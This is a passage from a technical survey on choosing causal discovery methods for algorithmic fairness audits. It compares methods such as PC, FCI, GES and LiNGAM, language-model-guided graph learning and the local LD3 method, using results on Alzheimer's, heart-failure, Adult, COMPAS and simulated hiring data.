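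GES correctly found that sex has a negative total effect on the score, but its graph was wrong about how that effect arises. The graph had nine routes from sex to the score, and the absolute values of their effects added up to about seven times the reference effect. Most of these effects cancelled out, leaving a total of −0.843, about 1.5 times the reference. The true route was among the nine but had the wrong sign. An auditor who used this graph to estimate how much of the effect runs through brain volume would have been badly misled.

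All the language-model results come from the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. Newer and larger models may well make fewer mistakes, so the figure of 12 in 15 is a poor guide to current error rates. The scoring problem affects graphs from any source, because one missing arrow in 19 barely lowers F1.

### The heart-failure study: a score that ignores direction

In the earlier study of the effect of gender on death among 299 heart-failure patients, Nagesh and colleagues scored four methods against a graph from one medical expert. That graph connects 27 of the 78 possible pairs of variables. The table adds F1, calculated from the published counts, and an empty graph for comparison.

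| Method | Correct edges | False edges | Missed edges | SHD, ignoring direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA-LiNGAM (a version of LiNGAM) | 10 | 3 | 17 | 20 | 0.50 |
| GES | 6 | 1 | 21 | 22 | 0.35 |
| PC and FCI | 7 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 0.37 |
| No edges at all | 0 | 0 | 27 | 27 | 0 |

None of the methods did well. The best graph had 20 errors, compared with 27 for a graph with no edges. The ranking also depends on the measure. GES scores better than PC and FCI on SHD but worse on F1, because a correct edge counts for more in F1.

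These scores also ignore the direction of the arrows, which is the larger problem. In the earlier example of race, age and a risk label, the mediator graph and the confounder graph have the same edges if direction is ignored. Their distance would be 0 on this measure, yet one gives a total effect of 0.21 and the other 0.05.

As described earlier, FCI's graph turned every covariate except ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) from a mediator into a confounder. This switch comes from either the direction of edges or their absence. Missing edges are the likelier explanation, since neither smoking nor a blood value can cause a person's gender. In the standard fairness model, a variable that FCI left unconnected becomes a confounder by default. FCI did leave some variables isolated, which is unsurprising with so few patients.

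The overall direct and indirect effects of gender on death also changed sign. The direct effect went from −6.88 percent under the expert's graph to +3.17 percent under FCI's, and the indirect effect went from −4.48 to +5.03 percent. But the standard deviations under the expert's graph were above 39 percent, so these sign changes could easily be noise. The contribution of ejection fraction, the only variable that remained a mediator, fell from 3.59 to 2.41 percent.

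The expert's graph is not a reliable standard either. It contains loops, which the usual formulas for direct and indirect effects do not allow, and it reflects one person's judgement together with the medical literature. The study also calculated fairness effects for only one learned graph, FCI's. It did not calculate what ICA-LiNGAM's graph, which had the best scores, would imply about gender, so we cannot tell from the study whether a better score would have brought a better verdict.

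### The semi-synthetic Adult benchmark

For *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Zanna and Sano built a version of the Adult dataset with a known causal graph. The graph has 28 arrows connecting 15 variables, which are named after the Adult columns. Only the names and the general subject come from the census; the records are simulated.

Their program draws age, sex, race and native country at random and generates the other variables in causal order. For example, sex, race and country determine education, and education and sex determine occupation. A person has a high income only if they belong to one particular sex and race and also have enough capital gains, years of education and working hours. Direct discrimination in the simulated data is therefore extreme.

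Zanna and Sano then made the data harder to analyse:

- They added random error to every numerical variable, with a standard deviation a tenth as large as the variable's own.
- They replaced 5 percent of the values of each categorical variable with a wrong category.
- They added a hidden confounder, which stands for social privilege and raises years of education, capital gains, working hours and the chance of a high income.

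They generated four datasets this way and averaged the results. They tested the methods already described and their own, which queries a language model about one pair of variables at a time. Their method chooses the next pair using a score that combines statistical association, the model's confidence and the number of earlier queries about the pair. The routes and effects in the table cover sex, race and age together.

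| Graph | Arrows | F1 | Direct routes | Indirect routes | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 28 | – | 2 | 25 | 0.623 | 4.272 | 4.894 |
| Language model with statistical scores | 17 | 0.585 | 2 | 3 | 0.519 | 0.247 | 0.766 |
| GES | 44 | 0.473 | 0 | 45 | About 0 | 2.892 | 6.293 |
| Language model, pair by pair | 69 | 0.470 | 3 | 222 | 0.519 | 6.136 | 6.655 |
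| LLM-BFS | 64 | 0.456 | 3 | 44 | 0.519 | 2.930 | 3.447 |
| PC | 33 | 0.382 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| DAGMA | 50 | 0.180 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NOTEARS | 27 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effects are on an unusual scale. Income is a yes-or-no variable here, and a change in probability cannot exceed 1, so the figures are useful only for comparison with each other. The GES row is also inconsistent, because its total effect is more than twice the sum of its direct and indirect effects.

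Zanna and Sano's own method has the highest F1, but whether it gives a good verdict depends on the audit question. It found both true direct arrows, from sex and from race, and no false one from age. It recovered 83 percent of the direct effect but only 6 percent of the indirect effect and 16 percent of the total. LLM-BFS had a lower F1 and more than twice as many arrows as the true graph, yet it recovered 70 percent of the total effect. The first graph is therefore better for detecting direct discrimination. The second gives a better estimate of the overall disadvantage, though partly by luck, since many of its routes are false.

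The high F1 also came partly from tuning that a real auditor could not do, because it requires the true graph. Zanna and Sano ran 200 trials of their method on each dataset with different settings and kept the trial whose graph had the best F1 against the true graph. They tried five settings each for NOTEARS and DAGMA.

The true graph has 12 arrows into income, but the published rule for income uses only five of the 12 source variables: sex, race, capital gains, years of education and working hours. The other seven arrows, such as those from marital status and occupation, represent no direct effect in the simulation. A method that learns from the data could find them only by mistake, so even a perfect one would have a recall of at most 75 percent. A language model can guess them from the variables' names, because it is plausible that occupation affects income. The scoring therefore favours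 methods that rely on names.

These idle arrows also inflate the number of true routes. Of the 25 indirect routes, 15 end in an idle arrow, so only 10 can transmit an effect. Finding three is therefore less of a failure than the table suggests, although the method still missed most of those 10.

In the simulated data, a fixed rule determines each person's education from their sex, race and country before noise is added. Among people who share all three, education does not vary, so no test can detect its influence on occupation. This breaks the faithfulness assumption and probably explains some of PC's poor results. Education is less predictable in real records, so PC might do better on them.

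Nothing in the simulation causes sex, race or age, and the hidden confounder is unrelated to all three. As in the Alzheimer's study, the total effect of each is therefore the raw difference in income, which an auditor can calculate without learning a graph. An auditor who used the raw differences would have avoided the very large errors in the last column and needed the graph only to divide each total effect among its causal routes.

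### A missing route looks fair and an invented one looks like discrimination

If a graph has no route from the protected attribute to the outcome, the effect calculated along such routes is exactly zero. NOTEARS and DAGMA produced this result in a simulation where sex or race prevented about half of the people from having a high income. A company that received such an audit would have no reason to question it, and the people the company disadvantages may never see the graph.

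A false route affects an audit differently depending on whether the auditor reads the graph or estimates the effect. In the semi-synthetic benchmark, LLM-BFS and the pair-by-pair method both drew a false direct arrow from age to income. An auditor who only counts arrows would report direct age discrimination. But the estimated direct effect was 0.519 with or without the false arrow, so the arrow added almost nothing to the estimate. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* attributes the large bias figures of these two methods to over-attribution. The table shows that the excess in the pair-by-pair graph came from its 222 indirect routes rather than the arrow out of age.

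Estimation only gives this protection if the rest of the graph is right. Suppose a graph of the Alzheimer's data has a false arrow from sex directly to the MoCA score. If the graph also has the arrow from brain volume to the score, the regression holds brain volume fixed and estimates an effect near zero for the false arrow. If that second arrow is missing, the regression attributes the whole effect of sex, about −0.57, to the false arrow. The auditor would then report a strong direct effect, although the true effect is entirely indirect. Under the rule that direct effects are always unfair and indirect ones may be acceptable, the auditor would call the effect unfair when it may be acceptable.

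Language models seem particularly prone to mistaking indirect effects for direct ones when they judge one pair of variables at a time. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models with downloadable weights and up to 72 billion parameters about pairs from six graphs that experts or earlier studies had published. When one variable affected another only indirectly, the models called the link direct 40.0 percent of the time. They accepted 36.0 percent of reversed arrows and 28.2 percent of the remaining pairs with no direct link.

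A model's stated confidence did not help identify these errors. In 80.8 percent of the cases where a model mistook an indirect link for a direct one, its stated confidence was at least 80 percent. Kumar and colleagues found agreement between prompts or between models somewhat more reliable, though the improvement was not statistically significant. The larger models had better average F1 scores on five of the six graphs, but they still drew too many arrows.

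In an admissions audit, this habit would add an arrow from gender to admission whenever gender affects admission only through department choice. Stereotypes could make the problem worse, as Zanna and Sano warn that models trained on web text may draw arrows that reflect social bias instead of an actual mechanism.

Nagesh and colleagues consider GoT-CD's omissions easier to guard against than the pair-by-pair method's false arrows, because a protected attribute with no arrows is conspicuous and a false arrow looks like any other. In one of their runs, the pair-by-pair method gave a confident verdict with the wrong sign. Their argument holds for the four graphs in which sex was isolated. It is weaker for a graph in which sex has several arrows and lacks only the one that matters, because nothing then looks unusual. Comparing the sum of the routes with the raw gap would help in both situations,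 if nothing confounds the protected attribute.

They also suggest changing the editing step so that the model must give a reason before it deletes an arrow out of a protected attribute. This resembles Malinsky's reversed burden of proof. The change would leave more false arrows in the graph and might lower F1, but that seems acceptable for an audit that estimates effects from data.

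## Choosing a discovery method for a given audit question

An auditor rarely needs every arrow in a causal graph to be right. An arrow from education to place of residence, for example, may matter when she measures how much of a hiring gap runs through residence, but not when she checks whether an employer uses sex directly in hiring. The table lists the minimum she needs to know about the graph for each kind of question.

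| Audit question | Least structure needed | What can stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does a direct effect exist? | The outcome's direct causes | Arrows among the other variables |
| How large is the total effect? | What lies upstream of the protected attribute and also affects the outcome | Everything downstream of the attribute |
| How does the total divide into direct and indirect parts? | Which variables are confounders and which are mediators | Arrows inside each group |
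| Which route carries the effect? | The arrows among the mediators, with their directions | Arrows among the confounders |
| Would this person have been treated differently? | The full graph and its equations | Nothing |
| Which features can a fair predictor use? | Which features descend from the attribute | How they descend from it |
| Does a fairness practice still work if the data change? | A graph with fitted equations that generates realistic data | The true direction of some arrows |

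These requirements follow from the definitions of the effects, and the causal ones assume that no hidden common causes interfere.

To check for a direct effect, the auditor can use the fact that the decision comes last. Under the usual assumptions, the attribute has an arrow to the decision if and only if the two are still related when all the other earlier variables are held fixed. One test is therefore enough in principle, but it has little power when there are many variables to hold fixed. Ten yes-or-no variables, for example, divide applicants into 1,024 groups, so 5,000 records leave about five people per group. Holding only the decision's other direct causes fixed gives the test more power, and the next section describes a method that looks for only those causes.

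Dividing the total effect requires only a list of mediators and a list of any confounders. *CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan, 2025) presents a software library that estimates group-level effects using these two lists. For individual counterfactuals, the user has to supply a full DAG, and the library then fits equations to it.

The individual results depend heavily on those equations. On law-school data, the library found a gap of 0.978 in predicted grades between white and Black students, more than half of it direct. The individual-level effect was only 0.001. Mahajan concludes that fairness can differ between groups and individuals, but the graph had no confounders, so if the 0.001 is an average over students, it should equal the gap. The two figures came from different fitted models, and at least one figure is probably wrong.

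A question about routes depends on directions that the data may not settle. In an invented example with linear relations and Gaussian noise, political belief raises an address index by 0.4 and community service by 0.3, and each unit of address raises service by 0.5. A hiring score rises by 0.2 per unit of address and 0.3 per unit of service. (The noise has a variance of 1 for address and 0.75 for service.) A graph with the arrow between address and service reversed fits the same data equally well, but divides the indirect effect differently:

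| Route from belief to score | Address → service | Service → address |
|---|---|---|
| Through address only | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Through service only | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Through both | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| All indirect routes | 0.23 | 0.23 |

An auditor who objects only to the route through address would report an unfair effect of 0.08 from one graph and 0.03 from the other.

A predictor that is counterfactually fair in Kusner and colleagues' sense can use any feature that does not descend from the attribute. *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge* (2024) finds such features by searching around individual variables instead of learning the whole graph. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses a different fairness criterion and does not need a graph. The user names the variables that are admissible grounds for a decision, and the method also keeps any feature that tests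 find unrelated to the attribute when those variables are held fixed. With few records, the tests are weak and can miss a proxy's link to the attribute. Using only features that certainly do not descend from the attribute is safer but reduces accuracy, as Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*.

### When the total effect equals the observed gap

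The observed share of high-risk labels or job offers in a group and the share under an intervention differ in only one term:

P(y | a) = Σ_c P(y | a, c) P(c | a)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_c P(y | a, c) P(c)

If the confounders have the same distribution in both groups, P(c | a) equals P(c) and the total effect is the raw gap. This always holds when nothing upstream of the attribute affects the outcome and the records are not a selected sample. An auditor who only wants the total effect then doesn't need causal discovery, and using a learned graph could only make her answer worse.

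Sex and ethnicity often meet the first condition. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) notes that they are usually root variables, meaning that nothing else in the graph causes them. A mother's ethnicity influences her child's, but the paper recommends treating the mother's ethnicity as part of the protected information. Political belief, religion and disability are different, because earlier circumstances such as income can influence both them and hiring.

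Mahajan's results include one case of each kind. On the Adult data, a logistic regression's predictions of high income favoured men by 20.3 percentage points. Of this gap, 16.5 points were direct, 3.9 indirect and none spurious, so the raw gap equalled the total effect, apart from rounding. On COMPAS, another regression's predictions of reoffending differed by 32.6 points between Black and white defendants. Confounding by age and gender accounted for 10.1 of those points, so treating the whole gap as a total effect would overstate the causal part by almost half.

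### From legal claims to audit questions

A legal claim usually determines which of these questions the auditor has to answer.

| Legal claim or defence | Audit question |
|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (disparate treatment) | Does a direct effect exist? |
| Indirect discrimination (disparate impact) | How large is the indirect effect, and perhaps the spurious one? |
| Business necessity, a defence to disparate impact | Which route carries the effect? |
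| One person's "but-for" claim | Would this person have been treated differently? |
| A claim that using an algorithm caused the harm | How large is the total effect on the algorithm's output, compared with human decisions? |

Researchers proposed this mapping, and Binkyte and colleagues leave open whether courts will accept causal measures. American disparate-treatment cases also usually depend on intent, which a direct effect can suggest but not prove.

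Researchers disagree about whether spurious effects count as disparate impact. Mahajan, following Plečko and Bareinboim, counts both indirect and spurious effects, whereas Binkyte and colleagues say spurious effects should not count as discrimination at all. An auditor needs to know which view applies before choosing a method, because spurious effects depend on the variables upstream of the protected attribute, while indirect effects depend on those downstream.

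In slides for a 2022 tutorial, Plečko and Bareinboim cite the rule that a disparate-impact claimant has to identify a policy of the defendant, because unequal numbers are not enough. An indirect effect through "residence" is therefore weak evidence unless the graph includes how the employer used residence, such as a rule that favours local applicants.

The business-necessity defence often makes a simple audit question harder. In their COMPAS analysis, Plečko and Bareinboim estimate an indirect effect of about 5.3 percentage points through all the mediators together, but that estimate is not enough if a court allows one mediator and forbids another.

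A route that the defence covers can still carry too large an effect. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) proposes that a prediction should show no effect along forbidden routes and the same effect as the real outcome along permitted ones. When a score is turned into a yes-or-no decision, a small difference between groups can become a large one. With a cutoff of 50 percent, for example, scores of 49 and 51 percent lead to opposite decisions. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes "strong" necessity, under which the law would tolerate this enlargement, from "weak" necessity, under which it would not.

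The but-for test for a single applicant is the hardest question in the table to answer, because an average effect does not identify which rejected applicants would otherwise have been hired. Testing the algorithm itself is much easier. Binkyte and colleagues compare the attribute's total effect on past human decisions with its total effect on the algorithm's predictions, and both calculations need only the variables upstream of the attribute. In their simulated hiring data, being liberal raised the chance of a human offer by 2.7 percentage points. An algorithm that relied mainly on where applicants lived turned this into a disadvantage of 8.4 points, even though it did not use political belief.

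### What the data rule out

Once the auditor knows what structure she needs, the properties of her records eliminate some methods.

| Property of the data | Methods it counts against | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical or mixed variables | LiNGAM, and NOTEARS and DAGMA in their linear forms | The methods' assumptions |
| Gaussian noise | LiNGAM | Tested on simulated data |
| A few hundred records or fewer | PC and FCI, if the finding is that an effect is absent | Calculated from the tests, and consistent with the Alzheimer's simulation |
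| Unrecorded common causes | PC, GES, BOSS and LiNGAM | The methods' assumptions |
| Feedback | All methods described so far | The methods' assumptions |
| Selected records | All except FCI | Proved for FCI, but not tested in audits |

PC, FCI and GES can handle mixed data if the auditor chooses a suitable test or score. LiNGAM would run if every variable were recoded as a number, but the noise around a yes-or-no decision cannot meet the method's assumptions. A language model given only variable names avoids all these limits because it does not use the records, but this also means that the data cannot correct its mistakes.

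Hidden common causes can create a false direct effect even when the decision is fair. Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt, in *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both* (2024), give the example of two university courses. Motivation improves results in both. The first professor discriminates against one gender, say women, and the second is fair. Among students with the same result in the first course, the women are more motivated on average, so they do better in the second.

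If the records omit motivation, a score-based method given the order of the courses will draw an arrow from gender to the second result, as if the second professor favoured women. PC without timing instead removes the edge between gender and the second result, because the two are unrelated overall, and makes the first result a collider, with a mistaken arrow from the later course to the earlier one. An arrow that runs backwards in time is therefore a useful warning that something is missing from the records.

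Feedback arises when a decision influences the causes of later decisions. A firm that hires few women may attract fewer female applicants the next year, and Binkyte and colleagues note that biased decisions can become training data for the next model. With records from several years, the auditor can often remove the loop by using a separate column for each variable in each year, so that hiring in 2024 influences applications in 2025, which influence hiring in 2025.

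Selection can mislead an auditor even if she never learns a graph. Binkyte and colleagues imagine hiring data drawn from labour-union records. Liberals are more likely to join a union, and so are people who get the job. Political belief and hiring are therefore related among the people in the records, even if the employer ignores belief. The raw gap in hiring rates then makes it look as if the employer discriminates against liberals. FCI allows for such selection in its output but cannot recover the missing people, so it is better to obtain the records of all applicants.

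### The cost of a wrong arrow

A regulator who screens 200 employers and a claimant who accuses one of them should use different settings. In screening, a missed edge ends the inquiry, while a false one leads only to a second look, so recall matters more than precision. The regulator can raise PC's significance level or lower the penalty in GES to keep more edges. Precision matters more in an accusation, because a false direct edge could harm an innocent employer. On the heart-failure data, ICA-LiNGAM found more of the expert's edges and would have suited screening better, while GES drew only one false edge and would have suited an accusation better.

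An accuser needs precision mainly for the arrow that represents the alleged discrimination. She needs recall for the arrows from mediators to the outcome, because a missing one can make an indirect effect look direct. She should also base the accusation on the estimated effect and its confidence interval, since an arrow can be present even when the effect is negligible. This advice follows from how errors in the graph change the estimates, and the studies described here have not tested it on real audits.

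### What prior knowledge adds

Cohausz and colleagues argue that a fairness auditor already knows which variables are protected and which is the target, and can therefore sort the variables into three causal tiers, with protected attributes first, the target last and everything else in between.

They tested these tiers on eight graphs whose true structure they knew. Five were standard test networks with discrete variables, and three were their own, with continuous variables. The graphs had between 5 and 37 variables. In each graph, they labelled some variables that had no causes in the graph as protected and one variable that had no effects as the target. They drew 30 samples each of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 records from every graph, for a total of 720 datasets. They ran PC-stable, LiNGAM and hill climbing on every dataset, with and without the tiers. Hill climbing changes one edge at a time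 for as long as the score improves.

| Method | Tiers | Correct edges | Wrong edges | Share of drawn edges that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-stable | No | 0.54 | 0.33 | 62% |
| PC-stable | Yes | 0.55 | 0.22 | 71% |
| Hill climbing | No | 0.58 | 0.38 | 60% |
| Hill climbing | Yes | 0.73 | 0.19 | 79% |
| LiNGAM | No | 0.52 | 0.98 | 35% |
| LiNGAM | Yes | 0.69 | 0.68 | 50% |

The counts of correct and wrong edges are divided by the number of true edges, so 0.98 means almost one wrong edge for every true one. The last column is calculated from these averages. With tiers, hill climbing found the most true edges and drew the fewest wrong ones, so an auditor would not have to trade recall against precision.

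PC might gain more from tiers than the table suggests, because Cohausz and colleagues used them only at the end, to direct edges that were still undirected. They state that no PC software accepted tiers, but Binkytė and colleagues had supplied tiers to PC in TETRAD in 2023. PC's two rows are also not fully comparable, because the reference graph changed when the tiers were added.

The tiers raised the share of true edges found from 0.62 to 0.71 at 10,000 records and from 0.54 to 0.62 at 1,000. At 500 records the share apparently fell from 0.54 to 0.49. This may be a misprint, because the share with tiers averages 0.61 over sample sizes but 0.66 over methods, and the two averages should match if they cover the same runs.

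Tiers improved the fairness verdicts less than they improved the graphs. The team also checked how well the methods classified each protected attribute, for example as having a directed path to the target or none. Tiers helped, but the team described the difference as "not very large". Hill climbing with tiers recognised more than 75 percent of the attributes with an ordinary path to the target, but only about 35 percent of those whose direct and indirect effects opposed each other. *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning* (Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt, 2025), a longer journal version, again reports that background knowledge improves both the graphs and the fairness assessments.

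Experts disagree about tiers, and the experiment could not test the effect of this disagreement because its tiers came from the true graphs and were always correct. Even the rule that nothing causes a protected attribute is contested. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) consider an arrow from occupation to gender in the Adult data defensible because occupations shape how society perceives gender. But the Adult column records a person's sex, which a change of job does not alter, so an auditor should forbid that arrow.

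The rule can also exclude true arrows. In Binkyte and colleagues' hiring example, socioeconomic status influences political belief, but the three tiers would forbid that arrow unless the auditor put socioeconomic status in the first tier with the protected attributes.

Experts are most reliable on questions that dates can settle. An auditor can enforce those answers as fixed constraints and treat disputed arrows as alternatives to compare. She should also ask people outside the employer's staff. *Causal Humility* points out that affected communities may know of informal mechanisms that administrative data barely record, such as jobs that go to acquaintances.

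### Judging a graph by the data it generates

Monjezi and colleagues chose among discovery methods by checking whether the learned graphs could generate realistic data. They wanted to test fairness practices, such as dropping the protected attribute before training a model. A practice that works on one dataset might fail on a slightly different one, so they needed many plausible variants of each dataset.

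They ran PC, GES and SIMY (an exact search for the best-scoring graph) on six datasets. They listed every DAG in each resulting equivalence class, fitted equations to each DAG and generated new records. To judge these records, they divided the real ones into 100 clusters. A generated record passed if it lay about as close to the centre of a cluster as real records typically do. The table gives the average share that passed.

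| Dataset | PC | GES | SIMY | Same graphs with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Bank | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Law school | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Students | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Heart disease | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Monjezi and colleagues conclude that GES did best, but no method came first on every dataset, and GES came last on the student data. The baseline in the last column kept the learned arrows and changed only their strengths, so the comparison shows that fitting the equations matters but doesn't show whether the discovered arrows matter. A random graph with fitted equations would have been a better comparison.

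This criterion is reasonable for generating test data, but it cannot validate a path-specific verdict. Graphs that imply the same data can have different routes, like the mediator and confounder graphs in the earlier example of race, age and a risk label. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can also generate realistic data, but it cannot be used to tell which routes are real.

In Monjezi and colleagues' study, GES left two edges undirected on Adult, which gave four DAGs. They trained models on data from two of these DAGs and measured the gap between men and women in the share of high earners whom the model correctly identified. When the DAG had the arrow gender → occupation, leaving hours and marital status out of the training data widened this gap by 0.15. When it had occupation → gender, leaving features out always narrowed the gap, by up to 0.13.

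The pass rates of the four GES graphs on Adult ranged from 0.13 to 0.58, but a higher rate may only mean that the graph's equations happened to fit better, not that its arrows point in better directions. The researchers used different types of equation for yes-or-no variables, counts and continuous variables, so reversing an arrow also changed the equations.

The test also examines records one at a time, so a generator that produced the same typical person over and over would pass. A direct effect of a few percentage points barely changes how typical any single record looks. Hidden common causes are another problem, because Monjezi and colleagues assume there are none.

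### The case for not learning a graph

Many audits could do without discovery. With 12 covariates, a full graph requires a decision about each of 91 pairs of variables, including pairs that involve the protected attribute or the outcome. The standard fairness model requires only 12 judgements, one for each covariate, about whether the protected attribute could influence it. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) describes the model as a template that reduces the modelling work while keeping the fairness measures computable from data.

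Discovery often cannot replace these judgements, because it may not determine whether a variable such as age is a confounder or a mediator. The auditor then still needs the expert knowledge she would have used to sort the variables, and the method may also have deleted an important edge.

A defender of discovery can reply that the template allows every arrow between the groups, so it implies no independences and no dataset can contradict it. An expert who puts a variable in the wrong group therefore gets no warning, whereas a learned graph may contain an impossible arrow that reveals a problem. The template allows a hidden common cause of the protected attribute and the confounders, but assumes that none links the mediators or the outcome to another group. FCI can sometimes detect a hidden cause that this assumption rules out. Grouping also cannot single out one mediator among several.

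It is also easy to group variables carelessly. *Fair Clustering* (2023) warns that the usual examples for each group do not carry over from one dataset to another. Mahajan, for instance, made country of residence a cause of gender in the Adult graph to replicate an earlier study. Some variables belong in neither group. Union membership after hiring is a consequence of the decision, so the auditor has to leave it out.

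Grouping still seems the better default for total, direct and indirect effects, because discovery requires most of the same judgements and adds its own errors. Discovery is more useful when a claim concerns a particular causal path, when there are too many variables to sort by hand, or when auditors want to check for hidden causes.

### A hiring audit step by step

The procedure below uses Binkyte and colleagues' simulated hiring data, in which liberals allege that an employer rejects them for their politics. The records contain political belief, socioeconomic status, hours of community service, urban or rural residence, and the hiring decision. Suppose there are 5,000 applicants and the records also include later union membership.

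Steps 2 to 4 follow from the formulas for the effects. The Mannheim experiment supports the use of tiers in step 6, and the rest is inferred from the methods' assumptions. None of the studies described so far has tested whether auditors who choose a method this way reach more accurate verdicts.

1. **Define the claim.** The claim is direct discrimination, the outcome is a job offer, and the population is everyone who applied. Data on union members or current employees would not do.
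2. **Calculate the raw gap.** The employer hired 28.9 percent of liberals and 37.3 percent of conservatives, a gap of −8.4 percentage points.
3. **Look upstream of the attribute.** Lower socioeconomic status makes people more likely to be liberal and less likely to be hired, so the gap is not the total effect. Adjusting for it gives a total effect of +2.7 points, which means that being liberal slightly helps overall. (The published equations draw status and belief independently, which would make the gap and the total effect equal, so the actual simulation must have linked them.) If the attribute were sex, the auditor could usually skip the adjustment.
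4. **Sort the other variables by date.** The auditor drops union membership because it comes after the decision. Community service and residence are mediators. She can now estimate a direct effect of −11.7 points, an effect of +13.5 through community service and one of +2.7 through residence. These do not add up exactly to the total because the hiring model is not linear.
5. **Check whether the claim needs more structure.** The direct claim does not, provided that the records include everything else the employer considered. If the claim concerned residence alone, the auditor would also need to know whether residence influences community service or the other way round.
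6. **Eliminate methods.** Hours are numerical, while residence and hiring are yes-or-no variables, so LiNGAM is out. If the file measures socioeconomic status only roughly, PC and GES could mistake its influence for a direct effect. The auditor could run FCI with a test for mixed data, and hill climbing as a comparison. She would put belief and socioeconomic status in the first tier, service and residence in the second, and hiring in the last.
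7. **Choose the settings by the cost of error.** Because this is an accusation, the direct effect should be clearly different from zero. The auditor keeps doubtful arrows from community service and residence to hiring, since dropping one could make an indirect effect look direct.
8. **Compare the effects, not just the graphs.** If both methods keep the arrow from belief to hiring, and the estimated direct effect is close to −11.7 points with a confidence interval well below zero, the claim has support. If FCI leaves the edge between belief and hiring unresolved, the auditor should say that an unrecorded cause could still explain the result.

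Here, the legal theory changes the verdict more than the choice of method would. Binkyte and colleagues would find direct discrimination against liberals and disregard the part of the gap that comes from socioeconomic status. Under the broader reading of disparate impact, the employer would also have to justify that part, which is about −11.1 points.

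## Learning only the direct causes of the decision

The hiring audit in the previous section needed only one arrow, from political belief to the job offer. PC and FCI learn the whole graph to get it, and a mistake at any step can change that arrow. Maasch and colleagues designed local discovery for direct discrimination (LD3) for this one question. It searches for the direct causes of the outcome, ignoring the arrows among the other variables, and then checks whether the protected attribute is one of those causes.

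### Two indicators of a direct effect

LD3 uses Plečko and Bareinboim's structural direct criterion, which equals 1 if the graph has an arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome and 0 otherwise.

The size of the effect comes from the controlled direct effect. This is the change in the average outcome when the attribute changes from a₀ to a₁ and everyone has the same fixed value m of the mediators:

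CDE(m) = E[Y | do(a₁, m)] − E[Y | do(a₀, m)]

The answer can differ from one value of m to another, so LD3's designers average over the mediator values in the whole population. With the confounders C also held fixed, the weighted controlled direct effect is

WCDE = Σ_m Σ_c (E[Y | a₁, c, m] − E[Y | a₀, c, m]) P(c) P(m)

The natural direct effect uses the same differences but weights them by P(m | a₀, c), the distribution of mediator values in the baseline group given c. In the earlier example where the effect of race differed between age groups, the natural direct effect was 0.09 if age was a mediator and 0.11 if it was a confounder. The weighted controlled effect is 0.11 in both cases, so the auditor does not need to know the direction of the arrow between race and age. With several variables, the choice of which ones count as mediators can change the weights but not the differences inside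 the brackets.

The controlled effect also requires weaker assumptions. Unlike the natural effect, it allows a hidden common cause of the attribute and the mediators. The natural effect also requires that the attribute not influence any common cause of a mediator and the outcome, which Maasch and colleagues describe as hard to verify. An auditor estimating the controlled effect can handle such a common cause by choosing a suitable estimator.

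The drawback is that subtracting the WCDE from the total effect gives the indirect effect only if the attribute does not change how strongly the mediators affect the outcome.

### How LD3 sorts the variables

In a hypothetical hiring audit, sex is the protected attribute and a job offer is the outcome. The auditor has data on five other variables but does not know how any of them relates to sex or to the offer.

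| Variable | True role | What LD3 does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Birth month | None | Drops it in round 1 |
| Height | Depends on sex, does not affect the offer | Drops it in round 1 |
| Vacancies at the time of applying | Affects the offer, unrelated to sex | Sets it aside in round 1, keeps it in round 3 |
| Degree subject | Depends on sex, affects the offer only through department | Drops it in round 2 |
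| Department | Depends on sex and degree subject, affects the offer directly | Keeps it in round 2 |

1. **Round 1** compares each variable with sex and with the offer. LD3 drops birth month because it is unrelated to both. It drops height because height tells us nothing about the offer among people of the same sex. Vacancies are unrelated to sex overall but related to it among people with the same result, since successful applicants of the disadvantaged sex tend to have applied when there were more vacancies. This pattern marks a separate cause of the outcome, and LD3 sets the variable aside.
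2. **Round 2** tests whether each remaining variable is still related to the offer when sex, vacancies and all the other remaining variables are fixed. Department is, so LD3 keeps it. Degree subject is not.
3. **Round 3** tests the variables that LD3 set aside, holding fixed sex, the variables from round 2 and any others it set aside. Vacancies are still related to the offer, so LD3 keeps them.
4. **The final test** checks whether sex and the offer are related among applicants to the same department. If they are, the structural direct criterion is 1.

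LD3 also returns the variables it kept, here department and vacancies, as the adjustment set for the weighted effect.

Each variable goes through at most four tests in round 1 and one more in round 2 or 3, so sixteen variables need at most 81 tests, including the final one. Twice as many variables need about twice as many tests. PC may have to try many sets for each pair, and in the worst case the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of variables.

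This saving makes LD3 more likely to miss causes in small samples, because the tests in round 2 hold nearly everything fixed at once. Maasch and colleagues tried LD3 on data simulated from a published model of Tuscan grape production. It found 55 percent of the outcome's direct causes with 250 records and 95 percent with 1,000, and returned no false causes at either size. At the same two sizes, PC found 36 and 21 percent, and NOTEARS found 70 and 65 percent. In an audit, a missed cause can lead to a false accusation. If LD3 missed department, the final test would show a relationship between sex and the offer even at a firm that ignores sex.

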